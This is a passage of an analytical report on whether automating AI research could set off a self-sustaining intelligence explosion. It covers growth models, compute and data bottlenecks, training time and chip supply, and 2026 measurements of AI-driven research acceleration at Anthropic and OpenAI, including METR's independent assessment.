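Tadepalli builds weak links into the loop itself. A company has a fixed number of human researchers, L, and a fixed stock of chips on which to run AI ones. As the level of AI technology, A, rises, AI becomes more capable and more efficient:

share of tasks only people can do = A^(−μ)

research output per unit of compute = cA^η

The exponents μ and η measure how strongly better technology improves capability and efficiency, and c is a constant. Multiplying output per unit of compute by the stock of chips gives X, the effective number of AI researchers. People and AI together produce research, R, with σ below 1. R replaces the number of researchers in Jones's equation.

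However many AI researchers there are, the human tasks cap research at

L ÷ (human-only share)^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0, this is Amdahl's limit, so a human share of one-tenth allows at most ten times as much research. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's preferred value, the same share allows up to 366 times as much. A factor of ten comes from people concentrating on a tenth of the tasks, and the remaining factor of about 37 from abundant AI work partly making up for scarce human work. Research also can't exceed L + X, the size of the workforce.

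For a company with 1,000 human researchers and a σ of 0.61, the model gives:

| Effective AI researchers | Share of tasks AI can do | Research output, in human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 90% | 207,000 |
| 10 million | 90% | 315,000 |
| unlimited | 90% | 366,000 |
| 1 million | 99% | 959,000 |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 1,001,000 |
| 10 million | 99% | 7.8 million |

Output keeps climbing only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve. If AI can do only 90 per cent of the tasks, greater efficiency can't raise output above that of 366,000 researchers. If the number of AI researchers stays at a million, greater capability can't raise output above that of about a million researchers, and progress then slows, as it does in Jones's model with a fixed workforce.

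Over time, the human cap rises in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)) and the supply of AI researchers in proportion to A^η, and research follows whichever rises more slowly. Each therefore has its own returns:

capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1−σ)β)

efficiency returns = λη ÷ β

Both must be above 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. Growth can be explosive here because automation depends on the level of technology, so faster progress also speeds up automation. Growth is only exponential when Aghion and colleagues have AI take over a constant fraction of tasks each year.

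### The calibration

Like r, the efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed for a fixed task falls about 2.5-fold a year, a continuous rate of 0.92, while the number of staff at leading companies grows at a continuous rate of 0.86 a year, which gives returns of 1.07.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from task lengths. He assumes that an AI system can do every task up to its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, and no longer ones. He also assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). With k at 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI automate 60 per cent of the work people still do.

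The time horizon has recently grown at a continuous rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this to software and leaves out the rest, which came from more compute. The capability returns are then

(1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.45

where 0.39 is 1 − σ.

To allow for uncertainty, he drew all six inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
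|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Efficiency alone prevented an explosion in 37 per cent of the draws, capability alone in 7 per cent, and both fell short in another 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns against reading the other 49 per cent, in which an explosion occurred, as the probability of one, because the figure reflects the ranges he chose. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency had the lower returns in 80 per cent of the draws.

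The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion happens. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of that uncertainty, compared with 24 per cent for knowing the other five inputs together. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85 per cent of the fastest fifth did.

The figure of 0.92 averages four estimates that disagree widely. Half the weight goes to a rate of 1.17, derived from the falling price of running freely downloadable models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Used alone, that rate would put the efficiency returns at 1.36. The lowest rate, 0.09, covers only the small part of the progress reconstructed by Gundlach and colleagues that doesn't depend on making models larger. It would give returns of 0.10, far too low for an explosion. However, it is based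 on the cost of training models, and the relevant cost here is that of running them. The price data are closer to the right quantity but cover a short period and few models.

### How far the assumptions can bend

In Tadepalli's model, the human share of tasks shrinks smoothly towards zero without ever reaching it. If 1 per cent of tasks always needed people, there would be no singularity, but research could still grow to 134,000 times what the human researchers could do alone. Even with σ at 0, the cap would be 100 times. If λ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in research makes progress ten times as fast, which would fit five years of progress into six months for as long as ideas didn't get much harder to find. A small permanent human role is therefore a stronger argument against endless acceleration than against an intelligence explosion in the looser sense.

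AI might instead take over the last human tasks completely, a case the model isn't designed to cover. The capability condition would then no longer apply, but the efficiency condition still would.

The evidence for the Pareto tail is thin. Tadepalli fits it to only 15 of METR's test tasks, those that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, whereas real research projects can last months. If the fit starts at one hour instead of four, k falls from 1.31 to 0.52 and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. Keeping the four-hour cutoff but setting σ to 0 lowers the returns to about 1.3. Either change alone leaves the returns above the threshold, but together they lower them to about 0.5.

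The length of a task may also be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, and they need little outside context. An experienced researcher might take ten minutes to see that a line of work isn't worth pursuing, but an AI system that can finish a day of well-specified programming might still get that judgement wrong. If short tasks like this are hard to automate, a longer time horizon will overstate how much research AI can take over.

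The model treats superhuman ability at a task only as greater efficiency on that task, a simplification that makes an explosion look less likely than it should. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement about which research to pursue.

The model's most serious omission, which works in the other direction, is the compute needed for experiments and training. Its chips only run AI researchers, who never have to wait for either. The 49 per cent is therefore about whether AI labour could replace human labour quickly enough if that compute were never in short supply.

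## Compute, data, training time and chips

A company that automates its research still has to divide its chips between running AI researchers, testing their ideas and training the next model, because chips that run agents can't run experiments at the same time. Tadepalli leaves that division to future research, but companies already face it. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

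### Experimental compute

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion expect millions of automated AI researchers to be stuck waiting for chips to test their ideas. Supporters reply that these researchers can make up for scarce experiments by coming up with better ideas, testing only the most promising ones, and running small trials before large ones.

The two sides disagree about the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between research labour and experimental compute. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use σ per cent more compute per researcher.

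The table shows what happens if a company gets far more researchers but no more experimental compute. It assumes compute initially takes two-thirds of the research budget, roughly the share Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI.

| σ | Research input with 1,000 times as many researchers | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| 0.89 | 5.7× | 29× |
| 1 | 10× | no limit |
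| 2.58 | 174× | no limit |

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration also depends on σ, and Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu derive three cases in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. If σ is above 1, the familiar condition that r must be above 1 applies. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of the budget must be above 1, which is why Ho and Whitfill divided their estimates by three. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps the research input, and progress can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

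A σ slightly below 1 still leaves room for a large burst of progress. If σ is 0.89, unlimited researchers would raise the research input 29-fold before the shortage of chips stopped further gains, compared with only 1.5-fold if σ is 0.5.

### Two estimates that disagree

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded to changing prices. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they estimated the number of staff, their wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training and research. They assumed that AI itself did no research in this period, which they consider safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

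Their first model treats raw compute as the input. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies responded by using much more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute look like good substitutes, and a software intelligence explosion looks possible.

The second model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest model. That number is research compute divided by the compute used to train the largest model. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, each full-size trial costs ten times as much. Whitfill and Wu found that the cost of such a trial had risen faster than wages, yet companies kept shifting their spending from staff to compute. If researchers could easily replace these experiments, companies should have shifted their spending towards staff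 instead. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this estimate, adding researchers is almost useless unless companies also run more large experiments.

So the same history supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. If trials of a fixed size remain informative, companies can learn more from them each year as compute gets cheaper. But if trials have to keep up with the largest models, companies have needed much of their extra compute just to keep learning as much as before.

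Better algorithms don't remove this limit by themselves. Suppose a company has enough research compute for three full-size trials a year, and its researchers find a way to train today's best model with half the compute. The company could now train that model six times a year, but it will also use the discovery to make its next model more capable. A full-size trial of the next model will take as much compute as before, so the company can still run only three a year.

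A company could run more trials by making its largest model smaller than its chips allow. If three chips go to training for every one that goes to research, moving half the training chips to research gives 2.5 times as much research compute. It also halves the compute needed for a full-size trial, so the company can run five times as many. The next model gets half the training compute, but one doubling of algorithmic efficiency would make up for that. The gain is smaller if training uses a small share of the chips to begin with. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. At that share, halving the training compute would only about double the number of trials.

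Extrapolating from small trials could help more. If researchers can predict how an idea will work in a large model from a trial a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many trials. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the condition for an explosion, because it raises the number of trials only once. Compute would become less of a limit only if AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small trials. Chan and colleagues consider this plausible, since extrapolation from very small models already works in some cases. But small trials can badly underestimate a discovery whose advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did.

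Neither estimate of σ is reliable enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that implies experiments used about nine times as much compute as training, though the two estimates may define research differently. An error in this ratio would matter only if it changed. The assumption is especially damaging to the second model, in which the ratio is the number of large experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that they are in effect holding that number constant, so the data can't show how companies behave when it changes.

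The first model has better data, but its result is less stable than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in a different way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the alternative results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. Using only the years from 2020 onwards gives 1.49, with a margin of error that includes values below 1. Another argument against the first model is that taking account of the size of the largest models completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input.

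Whitfill and Wu, writing with Cunningham and other colleagues, call their own earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. AI labour would make this cheaper, since a company could vary the number of agents on each team without hiring anyone. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

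### Data

Language models first learn from text that people wrote, and the supply is limited. Chan and colleagues report that, after 2028, new text will probably not appear online fast enough to keep AI improving even at its current pace. They add that people may struggle to write useful examples for systems more capable than themselves.

The shortage of text matters most if the supply of chips keeps growing. On a fixed stock of chips, a training run can't process much more text than today's runs, so a software intelligence explosion would depend on learning more from the same text. Some evidence suggests this is possible. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress so far has been "data-augmenting", meaning that new methods have much the same effect as more data.

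Developers can also have models produce their own training material, known as synthetic data. In mathematics, for example, a model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of solution more likely. The model can then move on to harder problems. No person has to demonstrate the solution, so the method can in principle take a model beyond human ability. It also replaces part of the need for human data with a need for more compute, because the model has to generate all those attempts.

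This works only where checking is fast and reliable. Much of AI research qualifies, because an agent can change a training program, run it, and measure whether the model learns faster. Chan and colleagues point out that agents can use this process to identify the changes that speed up their own progress. In biology, advances may depend on experiments that are slower, more expensive and less clear in their results. Confirming that a drug is safe, for example, takes far longer than running tests on code, which can finish in a second.

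Even within AI research, some work is easier to check than other work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster or improving its performance. Checking a new model architecture takes far more work, because someone has to train models with it, possibly large ones. Judging whether a research programme was worth starting can take months and yields a single result. So a company could have unlimited practice material for routine engineering but very little for the decisions that matter most.

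### Training time

A large training run can take three months or more, and a model can't help with research until it has been trained. Cunningham and colleagues use a rate of software progress that triples efficiency each year, which gives a 243-fold gain over five years. Only two three-month runs fit one after the other into six months, so to achieve five years of progress in that time, developers would have to make each new model's algorithms about 16 times as efficient as its predecessor's.

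But a company can also use better algorithms to shorten its training runs. If a run takes three months and algorithms become 16 times as efficient, the company could spend another three months training a model with 16 times the effective compute (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), about three weeks training one with four times as much, or six days reproducing the old model. The shorter runs produce less capable models but let the next round start earlier.

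If each model had algorithms four times as efficient as the last one's, the company could make each training run half as long as the last and still double the effective compute. Runs of 90, 45, 22 and 11 days would take a total of less than six months. Retraining therefore doesn't set a fixed time between generations, at least until runs become so short that other steps take longer than the training.

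The improvements are hard to find quickly enough. At a tripling a year, a fourfold gain takes about 15 months, and in this example researchers would have to find the last one during a run of 22 days. Shorter runs can sustain an acceleration but can't start one. Past gains from AI have been much smaller than fourfold. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that designs algorithms, had cut the training time of a language model by 1 per cent, which would take about a day off a three-month run.

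Developers can also skip the long training run and keep improving an existing model in post-training. The shift to reasoning models was a large gain of this kind. But a model's architecture is fixed after its main training run, so if researchers discover an architectural advance as large as the transformer, they have to train a new model to use it. Most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct also depended on training new models. Post-training can therefore improve models between long runs, but it may not replace those runs.

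Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would hold back AI progress. The arithmetic suggests that training time would matter most at the start of an explosion, before researchers have found ways to shorten training runs.

### The slower loops through chips

A software intelligence explosion would have to happen without the rapid growth in compute that has always accompanied AI progress. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If algorithms also became three times as efficient every year, effective compute grew 15-fold a year, and extra compute contributed about 60 per cent of that growth, measured in doublings. Without extra compute, software progress would have to run about 2.5 times as fast to keep effective compute growing at the same pace, and about 25 times as fast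 to increase that pace tenfold.

An explosion doesn't have to depend on software alone, however, because AI could also speed up the slower loops through chip design and chip production. In Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself rise as the loops get slower:

| Feedback loop | Chance that it is enough by itself |
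|---|---|
| Better software | about 50% |
| Better chip technology | about 65% |
| More chip production | about 80% |

These numbers are judgements, supported by qualitative explanations and by mathematical work that was unfinished at the time. Their order makes sense, though. Bloom and colleagues found that ideas got harder to find much more slowly in computer chips than in most other fields. Production needs even fewer new ideas, because a company that has automated one factory can build a second to the same design. But it does need land, energy, materials and construction time, so the loop most likely to keep accelerating would also take the longest to get going.

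Davidson and colleagues model several feedback loops running together. In their model, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. Chip designers and software researchers, for example, benefit from each other's advances. Higher output also funds more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is.

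A simplified example with two sectors shows how. Suppose that doubling the level of software technology makes software improve 1.74 times as fast (2^0.8) and chips 1.23 times as fast (2^0.3), and that doubling the level of chip technology makes chips improve 1.74 times as fast and software 1.23 times as fast. If only one sector doubled, its percentage growth rate would fall, because its speed of improvement would less than double. If both double, each improves 2.14 times as fast (2^1.1), so their percentage growth rates rise and progress accelerates. With more sectors, economists put the exponents in a grid and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network feeds back on itself. Growth is explosive whenever this number is above 1, and in this example it is 1.1.

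Cunningham and colleagues apply this method to an AI company and get three feedback loops, whose strengths they add together. In the first, better algorithms make AI better at finding further algorithms. In the second, better AI earns money that pays for training compute and data. In the third, that money pays for chips to run experiments and AI researchers. If the three strengths add up to more than 1, acceleration sustains itself. The second loop doesn't need new algorithms, so in principle AI could accelerate just by earning enough to buy more chips.

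World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* argues that growth is explosive when each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. In an ordinary economy, extra machines earn less and less because there aren't enough workers to use them. If AI can do the workers' jobs, a company can buy more labor as well as more machines.

Davidson and colleagues found, in a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, that fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. This suggests that small contributions from the rest of the economy can make up for a software loop that is too weak by itself. But a model of the whole economy is only as certain as its estimates of how strongly each sector helps the others, which is harder to measure than r.

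### How fast compute is growing

Part of the economic loop already operates inside AI companies. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

Revenue explains only some of this. Cunningham and colleagues observe that outside investors provide most of the money AI companies spend, so the companies' budgets depend on what investors expect AI to earn. The companies that build the data centres are also spending nearly all they earn. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Investors can fund the loop for a while, but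 it can't sustain itself until AI earns enough to pay for the next round of chips.

The loop is still weak in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

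The supply of AI chips is growing fast, but its growth rate has not been rising. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold. Growth that year was unusually high because companies were rushing to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the long run. Still, any help AI has given to chip design and production so far has not been enough to make the growth rate rise.

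Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. But Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. If so, an AI company that wants to run millions of AI researchers would have to outbid its own customers for chips, or turn those customers away and lose the revenue that pays for more chips.

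If training runs grow fivefold a year while the world's computing capacity grows only 2.6-fold, each year's largest run will take nearly twice the share of all chips that the previous year's did. Growth in training compute must therefore eventually slow to the pace of the chip supply, unless AI speeds up the chip supply first.

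## What has been measured inside AI companies

AI companies hold most of the data needed to measure the strength of the feedback loop. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published some of theirs, and Anthropic let METR see much more. The data cover three quantities: how much of the work AI does, how much more researchers achieve because of it, and whether AI progress has sped up. Because human work and compute are bottlenecks, a large change in one quantity can lead to only a small change in the next.

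### How much of the work AI does

Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Code counts towards this share whether an engineer dictated it to Claude step by step or gave Claude a goal and came back the next day, so the figure doesn't measure how closely people directed the work.

Another Anthropic measure distinguishes between these cases. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The share can't keep growing that fast for long, because it will reach 100 per cent after rising about fourfold. The remaining work may also be harder to hand over to AI.

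OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that month, announced that the company had done so. OpenAI also reported that its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures how long agents run, not what they achieve. An agent that spends all night on a failed experiment raises the number as much as one that makes a discovery in the same time. OpenAI warned that the overall pace of progress would probably lag behind its measures of activity, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

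Success rates are more informative. According to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), agents working alone in October completed an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success also varies by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. Agents are therefore still weak at one of the jobs that would most directly strengthen the feedback loop, since better inference code would let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips.

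These percentages cover only tasks that researchers delegated to agents (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). People tend to delegate tasks they expect an agent to complete, so agents would probably complete less than 46 per cent of all research tasks of that length. But people also delegate harder tasks as agents improve, so the doubling since March may understate how much agents have improved.

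An agent that succeeds at 46 per cent of tasks is also far from able to run a project alone. If a project needs five such tasks in a row and nobody corrects a failure, the agent would finish about 2 per cent of projects. With a 79 per cent success rate per task, it would finish 31 per cent.

OpenAI's researchers use these agents heavily despite the failures. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users as much as $23,000. Cunningham and colleagues explain how one could estimate AI's contribution to research from spending. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, and 20 per cent goes to one input, then 1 per cent more of that input would raise research effort by about 0.2 per cent. They found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI, and they consider that share one of the most useful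 numbers a company could release.

### Time horizons and their limits

METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. On software tasks, time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025.

In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra already thought the forecast was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026).

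But the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the five-hour figure were exact, the new model's horizon could be anywhere from almost the same to 13 times as long. The test suite has few very long tasks, and for many of those, METR has estimated how long a person would need rather than timing anyone. Once a model completes nearly everything in the suite, the results are weak evidence of how much longer a task it could handle. METR (2026) had enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January and expected to need more changes.

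In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR was finding the abilities of public models harder to measure. A time horizon near the upper limit of what the test suite can measure is good evidence that a model can do at least several hours of well-specified work, but it gives little indication of how much more the model can do.

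A single length also hides differences between kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues report that in the companies' own tests, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, but seldom solved complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

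### How much more productive researchers are

METR's best-known productivity experiment was a randomised trial in early 2025, in which experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks in their own projects. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, although they believed it was making them faster (METR, 2025). METR also gave a small set of the tasks to an AI agent working alone. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review, which suggests that much of the time saved on writing code could go into repairing it.

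That result applies to tools that are now almost two years old, and METR presented it as a snapshot. METR (2026) has since collected new data on how much AI speeds up developers. The more lasting finding is that people who work with AI every day were wrong in their own reports of whether it saved them time at all.

Most later evidence on productivity is still self-reported, and the reported figures have risen steeply. Respondents to METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026 reported a productivity multiplier of roughly 1.4 to 2. Anthropic's staff reported about 4 when the company surveyed them for the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April. In November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cited informal reports from Anthropic staff of about 12 with the company's internal models.

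"Four times as productive" can mean several things, which causes much of the difficulty. Someone who takes ten minutes to build a chart that would once have taken a day has worked far faster, but the chart may not have been worth a day's work. METR therefore asked separately about speed and the value of the work to a person's team. A fourfold gain could also mean working as if one had three extra colleagues, or as if one did everything four times as fast. The second is worth more because four people have to coordinate and duplicate some of one another's work.

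Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such surveys badly. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

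Kwa estimated a gain of about 2.5 times from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code. This estimate doesn't rely on how productive people feel, but it depends on how much of the extra code was useful. All this evidence clearly points to a gain, but the estimates of its size could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. A company could measure the gain much better by repeating METR's trial on its own staff, with some tasks randomly assigned to an older model.

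### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether progress itself has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

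The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so researchers can compare an old model with a new one even if the tests that challenged the old model are now too easy. METR fitted one rate of improvement to Anthropic's models from March 2024 to October 2025 and another to those since then, and compared the two:

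| Data and method | Recent pace, as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. METR judges overall that the company is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or near 3 times.

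METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors besides AI probably contributed in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. If the pace has doubled and 80 per cent of the increase came from AI, progress without AI's help would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI is making it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR says people are still necessary because AI can't yet make highly significant contributions, entirely by itself, to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

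Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement. Partway through, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divides compute between making models more capable and making them safe.

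METR disclosed two pressures on its own judgement. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

An outside evaluator seems to have been needed. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already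 crossed an early-warning threshold in the company's safety policy.

The benchmarks limit what we can conclude from the doubling. They cover tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on a growing number of these benchmarks. METR considers the link between benchmark results and broader, less tidy abilities uncertain.

### What a doubled pace implies about productivity

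Cotra reasons that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive.

1. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra puts this at roughly 2 to 3 times.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments doesn't change, the pace rises with the square root of researchers' productivity. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes researchers who are 4 to 9 times as productive.
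3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months Cotra thinks it might be about 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty.

This is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported but far above Kwa's estimate for the spring. The same reasoning can be used to calculate how much a given gain would speed up AI progress, using industry-wide growth rates of fivefold a year for training compute and threefold a year for algorithms. Kwa's highest figure of 2.83 times would make algorithms improve 1.7 times as fast and AI progress overall about 1.3 times as fast. A gain of 12 times would double the overall pace, even before allowing for the easy ideas running out.

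So the measurements agree only if researchers at Anthropic became several times more productive between the spring and October, or if experiments matter less than Cotra assumes. Otherwise, something other than AI must explain a good part of the doubling. Anthropic has the data to tell which explanation is right, but has published too little for anyone else to do so.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

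A faster pace doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues put a number on what that would take. Acceleration sustains itself in their model if

r × e × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the returns to research, and e is the proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one point on the ECI. The 6.5 comes from comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute, which shows that each doubling of compute adds about 4.5 points (6.5 times the natural logarithm of 2). The formula also relies on the assumption that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

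They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, so r is 1. The loop then sustains itself if e is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each one-point gain in a model's score has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself only if switching to it made Anthropic's research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

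The threshold is 15 per cent a point because, with r at 1, that is just enough to offset ideas becoming harder to find. If algorithms become 10 per cent more efficient, AI gains about 0.6 points, which at 15 per cent a point raises research effort by about 10 per cent.

Nobody has measured e directly, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive in the meantime, as they reported, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent (1.09^16 ≈ 4). By this estimate, a 10 per cent improvement in algorithms raises research effort by only 5 or 6 per cent, so the loop would not keep accelerating on its own.

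The 9 per cent figure is more likely too high than too low as an average for that period. A twofold gain in productivity would give only 4 per cent per point. The calculation also assumes that a gain in human productivity raises total research effort by the same proportion, though compute is a large part of that effort. If labour accounts for a third of it, even a fourfold gain in productivity gives only 3 per cent per point.

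But an average over 16 points can be well below the latest value. Suppose researchers were 1.4 times as productive as at the start after eight points, and 4 times as productive after all 16. The average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but each of the last eight points would have added 14 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

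The threshold is uncertain too. They list several published estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and each implies a different r. The table keeps their other assumptions fixed:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

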